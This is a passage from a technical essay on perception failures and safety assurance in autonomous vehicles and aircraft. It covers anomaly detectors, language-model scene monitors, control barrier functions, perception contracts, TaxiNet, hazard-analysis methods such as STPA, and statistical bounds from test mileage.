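Next, the researchers checked whether the missing activity came from the object or from the background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, then blurred the object in each photograph while leaving its surroundings sharp. Features whose activity dropped must have depended on the object. They then examined photographs of seven new kinds of object. In the photograph with the strongest anomaly signal, the top label scored about 7.5 points lower than it did for a typical known object. Features that normally respond to a known object and raise its score accounted for 6.2 of those points.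 Across all 857 photographs of new objects, these features explained nearly all the variation in the anomaly score.

The hypothesis led to three predictions, which Dietterich and Guyer tested using the *AUROC*. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen new object a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

- Max logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, because each label's score counts only the features relevant to that label. It did on all five datasets, for instance by 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10. On one dataset, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.454, which is slightly worse than guessing.
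- Hiding part of a known object should cause false alarms. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540.
- Training on extra classes should help, because the network learns more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a network that had to recognize ten raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

Mahalanobis distance may have failed for other reasons, and the photographs showed single objects rather than street scenes. But the blurring experiment supports the hypothesis more directly because it traces the anomaly signal to particular features.

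The second result matters on a road because parked cars and other people constantly hide parts of familiar objects. This kind of monitor may flag a pedestrian partly hidden by a bonnet but fail to flag a new kind of object that shares enough features with a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this failure the "familiarity trap": the more a new category resembles a known one, the more confidently a network tends to confuse them. A scooter rider has a pedestrian's head, arms and legs, so she may score highly as a "pedestrian" even though she is dangerous because she moves faster than one.

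Dietterich and Guyer also predict that a monitor that computes one score for the whole image will miss a new object beside a familiar one. A car in the picture activates all the usual car features, so the maximum stays high whether or not a horse is standing next to it. They recommend finding the objects first and scoring each separately. Because the software may still fail to draw a box around the horse, they also suggest learning to detect "interesting image content" of any kind. A region that stands out but activates few known features would then count as new.

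### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar scene

Scoring each object separately can also miss dangers that come from how familiar objects are combined. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, describe two cases from Tesla cars. In one, a truck was carrying unconnected traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. In the other, a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard made a car brake. The software correctly recognized a traffic light and a stop sign, which are both common in training data, but it did not recognize that the lights were cargo or that the sign was printed on a billboard. Elhafsi and colleagues call such scenes *semantic anomalies*.

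A language model might supply the missing concept because it has learned from text what trucks carry and what billboards show. The researchers built a monitor to test this in the CARLA driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a short written list, such as "traffic light on a truck". The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then answered four questions about each object: whether it is common, whether it could influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. It then classed the scene as normal or anomalous.

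Every anomalous scene tested made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as on a motorway or in the middle of a junction. The table compares the language model with two standard anomaly detectors. SCOD estimates how uncertain the object detector is, and the other measures an image's Mahalanobis distance from ordinary driving images.

| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards found | Traffic lights on trucks found | Strange objects found | False alarms in all ordinary observations |
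|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

The strange objects included an elephant, a boat and an aeroplane in the next lane. One alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view counted as a success, which inflated the detection rates. A monitor that flagged 12% of observations at random would have about a 72% chance of catching an anomaly that stayed in view for five seconds. The same rule applied to all three monitors, however, so it does not explain why the language model found so many more anomalies.

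The language model's false alarms would make it unusable on a road. At two observations a second, a false-alarm rate of 22% means almost 1,600 false alarms an hour. In ordinary scenes with working traffic lights, the rate was 46%. Many of these errors began in the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model found every anomaly and the false-alarm rate fell to 8%. That is still nearly 600 an hour, and no real car has perfect descriptions.

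The written list can also lose information. If the detector reports "traffic light" and leaves out the truck, the language model receives the same text as it would at a normal junction. This is aliasing between the detector and the language model, even though the camera recorded the truck. In two cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the model's verdict.

When used to flag the object detector's mistakes in ordinary scenes, the language model caught 9% of them, while SCOD caught 80% with a similar rate of false alarms. The monitors find different failures, so a car could need both kinds and would then have to handle false alarms from both.

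A second experiment tested whether a strange scene predicts that a machine will fail. A simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls with a distracting object nearby, such as a spatula with a purple head beside purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that people had considered confusing and only 16% of neutral ones. But when a confusing object was on the table, the arm failed in 52% of the episodes that the model flagged and in 68% of those it did not. The model's flags therefore matched human intuition about which objects might cause confusion, but did not identify the episodes in which this arm would fail. The arm had been trained end to end and also failed about 30% of the time with no distraction, often by reaching repeatedly for empty parts of the table.

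### Models that read the image directly

Elhafsi and colleagues expected models that take in images as well as text to avoid the losses in the written list. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on simulated versions of the same scenes and showed that having the whole image is not enough. GPT-4o classed a stop sign on a billboard as normal and described it as an important safety reminder. It flagged one truck carrying a traffic light, but only because the truck was out of line, and it did not mention the traffic light on another truck.

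The paper suggests that GPT-4o may lack the context to judge what confuses an automated car, and may have struggled with simulated images because it was trained mostly on real ones. If the first explanation is right, the monitor needs information about how the particular car behaves as well as general knowledge. For example, whether a billboard is dangerous depends on whether the car obeys signs on billboards, which the image doesn't show. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about what current models would miss.

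Newer models may make fewer errors, but their response time still matters. At 14 m/s, the car in the earlier examples stops in about 23 metres. If it first has to wait up to half a second for the next observation and two seconds for an answer, it may need 58 metres. That delay could be acceptable for a billboard visible from far away, but not for a child who runs out from behind a van.

Long answers make the delay worse. In the prompt that Elhafsi and colleagues used, the example answers are about 80 words per object, so a street with twelve objects would need roughly 1,000 words. A model that produced 100 words a second would take ten seconds, and the car would travel 140 metres in that time. *Reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, would take longer at the same number of words per second. Engineers could have the model assess the objects in parallel, but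 it might then miss the relations between them, which were the reason for using it.

VL-Anomaly uses language without producing written answers. It relies on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from 400 million captioned images. During training, He and colleagues bring the network's features closer to CLIP's representations of the 19 known class names. Clouds and oddly coloured trees then match "sky" and "vegetation" better and cause fewer false alarms. This training refines the network's existing concepts but, as the researchers make clear, does not add new ones. VL-Anomaly can therefore flag an elephant as unknown but gives the planner no information about how it might move.

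### Avoiding anything solid

A car does not need to name an object to avoid driving into it. *Occupancy detection* divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each contains something solid. If the software starts with no opinion about a cell, and each observation $y_i$ gives a probability $P(o \mid y_i)$ that the cell is occupied, it can combine them by multiplying the odds:

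$$\frac{P(o \mid y_{1:t})}{1 - P(o \mid y_{1:t})} = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{P(o \mid y_i)}{1 - P(o \mid y_i)}$$

Three observations that each indicate a 70% chance that a cell is occupied raise the probability to about 93% if their errors are independent and the cell's contents stay the same. The planner avoids any cell whose probability is above a set limit, so a horse, a vending machine and the utility pole in Phoenix would all count as obstacles without a label or a "damage score".

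The obstacle track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* tests how well camera-based methods separate drivable road from everything else. One method Chan and colleagues tested, *road inpainting*, repaints parts of the image as plain road and flags places where the result differs from the original. It missed 79 of the 388 obstacles, fewer than any of the other ten methods. But it also falsely flagged 580 regions, nearly four times as many as the maximised entropy method.

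*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) combines the same idea with a language-based check. The software takes the area that a network has labelled as road, fills in its outline and treats any gap inside as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If any class scores above 80%, the software dismisses the gap as an ordinary object. Otherwise, it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99. Yan and Elger report that their method had the highest average precision of those they compared on one set of images with small objects on the road. But CLIP's percentages also come from a softmax, so a new object could match one of the listed classes by default and be dismissed. The researchers can add broad descriptions, such as "an unexpected object on the road", that a new object could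 match instead.

Occupancy detection can register an object without identifying it, but it doesn't predict what the object will do. A pedestrian standing at the kerb fills the same cells whether she is about to cross or is waiting for a friend. In the Tempe crash, braking for any object in the car's path would have come too late under the software's own limits. Measuring how occupied cells move would help with a towed pickup, but not with a deer that hasn't bolted yet.

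Some hazards are not solid. Floodwater can look like a flat, empty road, and an open manhole is empty space. A red light and a school bus's stop arm matter because of what they require drivers to do, and they are usually outside the car's path. A car can also make the opposite error and brake hard for a drifting plastic bag because it fills a few cells of the occupancy grid. The car may then be hit from behind. To drive past the bag but stop for a brick of the same size, the car needs to recognize what the object is made of.

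### Hazards that leave no trace

Every monitor described here computes its score from the observation, so aliasing limits monitors just as it limits controllers. The warehouse robot's scan below the steel beam may even be the most common kind in its training data, because clear aisles produce it too. The anomaly score is therefore low, the networks' predictions agree, and the occupancy map shows free space. A language model given a description of the scan would also have no basis for flagging a hazard.

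Fog is a partial exception because it changes the image even where it hides the hazard. A monitor may flag a foggy street as unfamiliar, and the car can then slow down, as it would after a sensor-quality warning. But engineers often respond to such alarms by adding foggy images to the training set. The monitor then stops flagging fog, even though the fog still hides a lorry beyond the camera's range.

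## Keeping control safe when perception is wrong

A monitor helps only if it raises an alarm. Control engineers also guard against undetected errors by assuming that an estimate lies within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the true state, then choosing an action that would be safe in every state within that distance of the estimate.

### Braking with a margin for error

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 m/s. With the delay and braking force used earlier, it needs about 43 metres to stop. If the estimated distance $\hat{d}$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the car avoids a collision as long as it starts braking while

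$$\hat{d} - \varepsilon \ge d_{stop}$$

With a bound of 5 metres on the distance error, the car has to brake by the time the lorry appears to be 48 metres away. If the camera has overestimated the distance by the full 5 metres, the lorry is really 43 metres away and the car stops just short of it. If the camera has underestimated by 5 metres, the car stops 10 metres early. The speed estimate may be wrong too. If the car could be travelling at 21 m/s, its stopping distance could be 47 metres, so it has to brake by the time the lorry appears to be 52 metres away.

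The error bound has to hold for every estimate, because a network whose distance errors average one metre could still be 15 metres off in one image out of 100, and safety might depend on that image.

### Safe sets, invariant sets and barrier functions

A *safe set* contains every state that the engineers accept. For this car, it could be all states in which the gap $d$ to the lorry is at least zero:

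$$S = \{x : d \ge 0\}$$

A car 5 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s is still in this set, although no brakes could keep it there. Engineers therefore look for an *invariant set* $R$ inside $S$, from which the controller always has an action that keeps the system in $R$:

$$R \subseteq S, \quad \text{and for every } x \in R \text{ there is a } u \text{ with } f(x, u) \in R$$

If we ignore the delay before braking, this set contains all states in which the gap is at least $v^2/2a$.

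A *control barrier function* $B$ measures how far inside the invariant set the system is. Here $B = d - v^2/2a$, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The car stays inside if every action satisfies

$$\dot{B}(x, u) \ge -\alpha B(x)$$

where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it never falls below zero. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, a margin of 40 metres may shrink at 20 m/s, but a margin of 10 metres may shrink at only 5 m/s.

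For this car, the condition requires a deceleration of at least $a(1 - \alpha B/v)$. At 20 m/s, the car need not brake if the margin is 40 metres, must brake at 3 m/s² or more if it is 20 metres, and must brake at the full 6 m/s² if it is zero. Engineers can apply this condition as a filter on any planner. The filter leaves the planner's action unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise makes the smallest change needed to satisfy it.

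### Allowing for errors in the state

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted this filter to a controller that has only an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the state. They assume that the error for an observation $y$ never exceeds a known bound $\varepsilon(y)$. The chosen action must then satisfy the barrier condition in every state within the bound. To avoid checking all of those states, they subtract a worst-case penalty:

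$$\dot{B}(\hat{x}, u) - \varepsilon(y)\,\big(k_1 + k_2\,\|u\|\big) \ge -\alpha B(\hat{x})$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how much the terms of the condition can differ between nearby states. The penalty grows with the size of the action $u$ because a strong action based on a wrong estimate can do more harm. If only the car's distance estimate is uncertain, the formula amounts to subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the margin. At 20 m/s, with an apparent margin of 20 metres and an error bound of 5 metres, the minimum deceleration rises from 3 to 3.75 m/s².

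Dean and colleagues prove that a controller that always satisfies this condition keeps the system in its safe set. They also rearrange the condition to find the largest error the controller can tolerate in each state, and how many training images engineers need from similar states. In their model, the error bound has a fixed part and a part that shrinks with the square root of the number of images. Suppose the fixed part is 1 metre and the other is 10 metres divided by that square root. A state that tolerates an error of 2 metres then needs more than 100 images, and one that tolerates 1.5 metres needs more than 400. Engineers should therefore collect more images from states where the controller can tolerate less error.

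The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave its safe range, while the robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt. However, the largest estimation error with the robust filter in that test was 0.201, slightly above the bound of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly apply to that run.

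If $\varepsilon$ is too large, no action may satisfy the condition. The car in the example would need more than its full braking force whenever its apparent margin was smaller than the bound. Dean and colleagues describe a common workaround that lets the filter violate the condition at a high penalty. The filter then always returns an action, but that action may be unsafe.

### Perception contracts

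A single bound can be too strict in easy conditions and too loose in hard ones. A *perception contract* sets a different range of acceptable estimates, $M(x)$, for each state. It has to meet two conditions. The first, *conformance*, is that the real perception software stays within the range for every state and every environment $e$ in a chosen set $E$:

$$h(s(x, e)) \in M(x)$$

The second, *correctness*, is that the machine would stay safe even if it received the worst estimate in that range at every step. If both hold, the real machine is safe in those environments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, build such contracts from data:

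1. They sample positions and lighting conditions in a simulator and run the real perception software on the images.
2. They fit a range around the typical estimate for each state, wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates, such as 90%.
3. They calculate everywhere the aircraft could go if each estimate could be anything in its range.
4. If it could leave the permitted corridor, they divide the starting positions into smaller groups, drop the worst lighting conditions and repeat. If a whole group is certain to leave the corridor, they report it as a counterexample.

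Engineers can also start from the safety requirement and work out what conditions the network's estimates must meet for the system to satisfy it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this approach to an aircraft-taxiing system.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft that starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and uses a camera to find the runway. After 12 rounds, the method found a set of lighting conditions in which the contract satisfied the requirement. All 30 test landings in those conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of the 10 landings in the excluded conditions left it. In a second test, a simulated drone flying through a series of gates stayed within its limits in all 20 runs inside the approved fog and light conditions and exceeded them in 19 of 20 runs outside those conditions.

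The method also uncovered an unexpected hazard. In near-normal daylight, the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the software to find its markings, although the same angles made the markings easier to find in dimmer light. Engineers who tested brightness and sun angle separately could have missed this.

The proof requires every estimate to fall within the contract, but the landing contract contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates. In the 30 test landings it contained 98.6%, which left about 14 estimates outside it per landing. Those errors did no harm, probably because later estimates brought the aircraft back on course, but the theorem doesn't cover them, nor would it cover 14 bad estimates in a row. Thirty safe landings are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

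### Correcting the estimate while driving

A perception contract gives the possible estimates for a known state, but a moving car has only an estimate, so its controller needs the set of states that could have produced it. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a model to supply a set of states that contains the true one with high probability. A quadcopter that used this set landed safely on a pad, while the baseline controller without it failed.

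Miao and colleagues use the same reversal to correct a car's estimates. They drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 weather settings and recorded 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so it can return a different possible state each time it processes the same estimate. The software picks the riskiest of these states and passes it to the car's existing controller. If the camera-based estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead is 30 metres and the possible distances range from 22 to 34 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 22 metres.

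The paper's guarantee holds if the controller is safe with perfect perception, the true state is always in the set of possible states, and an action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. The third condition is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 22 metres will also stop within 34. It is harder to satisfy for steering. If the car could be 1 metre left of the lane's centre or 0.9 metres right of it, steering right would correct the first position but worsen the second.

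The experiments covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used its real perception software. The correction kept those nine safe and prevented a crash or lane departure in 33 of the other 45. Journeys took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

In the remaining 12 cases, the true state fell outside the predicted set, so the second assumption failed. The true state also fell outside the set for 8.8% of the test data. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering method, and none involved the simplest of the three methods. The steering method therefore seems to affect how much harm a perception error does, although the methods also take the car through different positions.

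### TaxiNet

Researchers have applied several of these ideas to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. It uses a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance $p$ from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error $\theta$, in degrees. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), the steering angle is

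$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

A steady error in $p$ does not average out. If the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right, the aircraft settles 2 metres left of the centreline, because the network estimates its position there as zero. This is outside the 1.5 metres that Boeing required it to stay within.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran more than 4,000 simulations of the taxiing system, each lasting 30 seconds. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and then stay within that distance. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers reran the failed cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the requirement,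 so the network had caused the failures.

TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and where a crossing runway interrupted the markings. It also behaved erratically on clear afternoons. The aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and the erratic behaviour stopped when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. The shadow failures are misinterpretations, because a person looking at the same images could tell the shadow from the centreline. At the crossing, part of the input was missing, though a system with memory could have continued straight ahead.

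Retraining removed some of these failures:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New images from varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, spread more evenly over those conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, with extra ones near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still typically strayed several metres at the crossing and did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. When the researchers continued training an existing network with added images of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues consider even a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system. Random noise in the images also impairs steering. In *SAVER* (2024), an aircraft that started 5 metres off the centreline had less than a 90% chance of getting within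 1 metre of it after taxiing for 100 metres.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how TaxiNet's errors would add up over a journey. They divided the aircraft's positions into five bands and used 11,108 images to count how often the network confused one band with another. They did the same for heading, then replaced the camera and network with the resulting probabilities. A program could then calculate the chance that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

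They also added a runtime monitor. On a separate set of images, they had found patterns of activity inside the network that always came with large errors. When an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The monitor rejected 1,983 of the images, about 18%. The average position error fell from 1.19 to 1.07 metres, and the calculated chance of both kinds of accident fell too. The improvement was uneven:

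| True position | Placed correctly: no monitor | Placed correctly: monitor | Placed in the centre: no monitor | Placed in the centre: monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Far left | 25% | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| Near left | 37% | 44% | 63% | 56% |
| Centre | 84% | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Near right | 66% | 63% | 34% | 37% |
| Far right | 36% | 42% | 24% | 23% |

The network was most accurate in the centre, which Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute to training mainly on aircraft that followed the centreline. It was much less accurate near the edges, where an error is most dangerous. Even with the monitor, it placed the aircraft in the centre in almost a third of the far-left images.

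The calculation also treats successive images as independent. If each has an 18% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row should happen about three times in 100 million. But a shadow stays in view from one image to the next, so the real aircraft would probably abort more often than calculated. If the monitor accepts the shadow images, the network may repeat its error and keep steering the aircraft towards the edge.

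### Hazards outside the bound

A bound on an estimate protects only against errors in quantities that the system estimates. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the perception software reports the distance to the vehicle ahead, "provided there is one". A 5-metre bound can reduce a reported 30 metres to 25, but if the software fails to detect the vehicle, there is no distance to correct.

Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, which excludes this problem. Aliasing violates that assumption, as with the warehouse robot and the steel beam.

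Engineers could also write a contract for detection. For example, it could require that whenever the software reports an empty road, there is no vehicle within 30 metres. The controller would then limit speed as if a lorry were stopped just beyond that distance. But engineers would have to show that the detector never misses a vehicle within 30 metres, including kinds of vehicle that were absent from their tests.

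The guarantees also depend on an accurate model of how the scene will change. In Tempe, the software had a usable position for the woman but forecast her path wrongly. A tighter bound on her position would not have corrected the forecast, and a barrier function that relied on the wrong forecast would have let the car keep approaching.

A bound fitted on test data can also fail in new conditions. Li and colleagues need about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% sure that a contract's measured conformance is at most one percentage point too high. But that calculation is valid only if the samples come from the same distribution as the conditions in use, and they list changes in that distribution as a limitation. Suppose an estimate stays within its bound 99% of the time in ordinary light and 60% of the time in glare, and glare makes up 1% of the test data. The estimate stays within its bound 98.6% of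 the time overall, but falls outside it 40% of the time when the car is driving into a low sun.

More samples don't help if the engineers leave out the condition that matters. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to list the environmental factors that affect perception. A team that varied fog and rain but always tested TaxiNet at noon would have missed the shadow.

### Whether stopping is a safe fallback

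Supporters of these methods can reply that a machine doesn't need a guarantee for every condition if it can switch to simpler, more cautious behaviour outside the conditions it was tested in. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds such a fallback to TaxiNet. When a detector flags images as likely to lead to failure, the aircraft slows down. It resumes normal control when the images look safe, and may stop completely if they don't. In two simulated examples, the aircraft left the runway under the original controller but stayed on it with the fallback.

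This works well for an aircraft taxiing at walking or running pace, because a stationary aircraft can't leave the runway and can usually wait for help. The fallback also works without identifying the cause of the problem, so one response can cover glare, rain and a damaged camera. But something has to trigger it, and the same detector was poor at predicting failures on a runway with yellow lines, because none of its training images had yellow lines.

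Stopping can also be dangerous. An aircraft on final approach can't stop, so it has to climb away and try again. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. In San Francisco, by contrast, the Cruise car should have stayed where it was, because pulling over injured the pedestrian further. The right fallback therefore depends on the scene, which the system has to interpret just when its perception is least reliable.

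Whether stopping is safer than driving on also depends on how often the alarm is right that the car has misread the scene. Suppose a car that stops in a motorway lane is hit once in 1,000 stops, and a car that drives on through a scene it has misread crashes once in 20. If one alarm in ten is right, driving on leads to a crash after one alarm in 200, so stopping is five times safer. If only one alarm in 100 is right, driving on leads to a crash after one in 2,000, so stopping is twice as dangerous. Slowing down and leaving a larger gap could be better than either.

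Even a correct alarm can come too late for the car to recover. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a car can still complete its planned route. Most of the remaining failures happened after the fallback had started, because dense traffic and closely spaced checkpoints left the car too little room. These failures were missed route goals, not necessarily crashes, but a car looking for a safe place to stop can run out of room in the same way.

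Engineers can reduce this risk by including the fallback in the invariant set. The car would then enter a state only if it could still reach a safe stop from there, even if its perception failed a moment later. For example, it would wait before a level crossing until there was enough clear road on the far side. To apply that rule, the car has to recognize the crossing before reaching it.

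## Finding missing inputs and concepts before and after deployment

A car can stop before a level crossing only if its designers considered level crossings. Before deployment, engineers look for such omissions by searching systematically for possible failures. After deployment, they study the failures that occurred and must then check whether the repairs worked. Waymo's recalls over school buses and floods are useful examples because the company had to describe each defect and its remedy publicly, and later events tested the remedies.

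### A school bus in STPA

Suppose engineers are designing a driverless car that must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay there until the bus ends the signal. STPA, the hazard analysis built on Leveson's idea of a process model, has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. Here the loss is an injured child, and the hazard is a car moving past the bus while children may be crossing.
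2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The car's planner controls the brakes and relies on the perception software. A remote employee can answer the car's questions and relies on what the car sends.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. For each unsafe command, work out why a controller might give it.

Step 3 uses the same four questions for every command. For "hold the brakes", they give:

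| How the command could be unsafe | Example with the school bus |
|---|---|
| The planner doesn't give it | The car drives past without stopping |
| The planner gives it where it causes a hazard | The car stops on a level crossing behind the bus |
| The planner gives it too early or too late | The car brakes after passing the stop arm |
| The planner ends it too soon or holds it too long | The car stops, then drives on with the arm still out |

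The last row has at least three possible causes. The camera may lose sight of the lights, which is missing input. The software may detect the lights but conclude that the car should get out of the bus's way, which is misinterpretation. Or a remote employee may tell the car that the bus isn't signalling. The car moves the same way in each case, but each cause needs a different fix. This list is easy to write now because the second and third causes have since occurred on real roads.

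### Guide words for a camera

STPA starts from commands and works back to perception, while CV-HAZOP follows light from its source through the air to the objects in a scene, then through the lens and electronics to the algorithm. Oliver Zendel and colleagues created CV-HAZOP in 2015 by adapting HAZOP to computer vision. Chemical engineers had developed HAZOP in the 1960s, applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to the flow or pressure in each pipe. At each stage of the light's path, Zendel and colleagues combine every parameter with every guide word and ask what the combination could mean. Their published checklist has more than 900 hazards.

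A few combinations for the school bus might be:

| Stage and parameter | Guide word | Possible meaning | Effect on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, brightness | More | Low sun shines into the lamps | Lit and unlit lamps look alike |
| Air, transparency | Less | Fog | The lamps fade before the bus does |
| Object, visible area | Part of | The car approaches from the right | The bus hides its own stop arm |
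| Sensor, timing | Periodic | Shutter and strobe keep in step | Every frame shows dark lamps |

The third row resembles a real event described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's first school-bus investigation. A Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a bus from a side street, while the stop arm was on the left. The arm's position can't explain the whole failure, because the car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the left side past the extended arm.

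The fourth row is less obvious. Suppose a lamp flashes for 20 milliseconds twice a second, and a camera takes ten frames a second with an exposure of 5 milliseconds. The flashes repeat exactly every five frames, so their timing relative to the shutter never changes. In a quarter of the possible alignments, one frame in five catches a flash. In the rest, no frame does, and the bus looks the same as one with its lights off. Real clocks drift, which eventually breaks the pattern, and a longer exposure makes missing every flash less likely. Tests that use only steady lamps would not reveal the problem.

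### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken. Engineers using it look for *triggering conditions*, which are circumstances that turn a latent weakness into hazardous behaviour. The weakness can be in the system's performance or in its specification. For example, a strobe light flashing in sync with a camera's shutter triggers a performance weakness. If the system's rule about making way outranks its rule about staying still, a bus that appears about to move off triggers a weakness in the specification.

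The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests confirm that the car stays put | Engineers know that it drives on and must change it |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | Nobody knows that the car would drive on |

Engineers shrink the known hazardous area by redesigning the system or restricting where it operates, and the unknown hazardous area by searching, simulating and driving. But a scenario's place in the table applies to only one version of the software. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a new failure around school buses, so passing a test in July would not have shown that the fleet was safe around them in September.

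### Whether the searches find real gaps

Leveson and Thomas report in the *STPA Handbook* that, in side-by-side comparisons, STPA found everything older methods found, plus further scenarios, many involving software. They add that in some comparisons the system had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only STPA found its cause. Such blind tests are much better evidence than a long list of scenarios, which may include many that don't matter. But Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, and there are only a handful of these tests.

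To test their CV-HAZOP checklist, Zendel and colleagues marked the listed hazards in two standard collections of test images and ran six algorithms that estimate depth from a pair of cameras. The algorithms did clearly worse in the marked areas than on average, so the listed hazards impair real software. The experiment can't measure how many hazards the checklist lacks.

Checklists of hazards cover combinations poorly, because 900 hazards form more than 400,000 pairs, too many for any team to test. Li and colleagues found one such combination in their landing tests, where glare depended on both sun angle and brightness. Finding a hazard also doesn't always make anyone safer. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks but left its operator to handle that danger.

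### What a clean record can rule out

After the search, developers drive, and the question becomes how much a clean record is worth. Suppose a dangerous event happens at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and each occurrence is independent. The chance of seeing none in $N$ miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

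$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

With no events in a million miles, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below three per million miles.

Cruise expected its collision problem to be much rarer, recurring once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show by driving alone that a repair had reduced the rate below one in 10 million miles, Cruise would need to drive 30 million miles without such a collision, or 300 million miles for a rate below one in 100 million. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that pace, 30 million miles would take 15 weeks and 300 million would take almost three years.

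Cruise's estimate can't have come from counting crashes. A single event in $N$ miles is compatible with any rate between about $0.025/N$ and $5.6/N$, a range of more than 200 to one, and Cruise's range is only ten to one. The company says it spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and simulating similar circumstances. Simulation is a sensible way to study a rare event, since engineers can put a simulated person on the ground in front of the car thousands of times. But the narrower range depends on whether the engineers chose the right circumstances, and Cruise gives no mileage or number of simulations in its recall report.

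Miles driven with old software can also be a misleading guide to how often new software fails. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. Even if it had never wrongly passed a school bus, the upper bound on the rate would have been one event per 33 million miles. Waymo later linked 12 citations to its August release, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one per 1.2 million miles, or some 27 times the bound. The bound was correctly calculated, but from miles driven with software that the cars no longer ran.

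For this hazard, the number of times a car met a school bus with its signals on is a better $N$ than miles driven, because miles on a motorway at midnight provide no evidence about how the car responds to school buses. If 3,000 such encounters pass without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is one in 1,000 encounters.

### How much remains unseen

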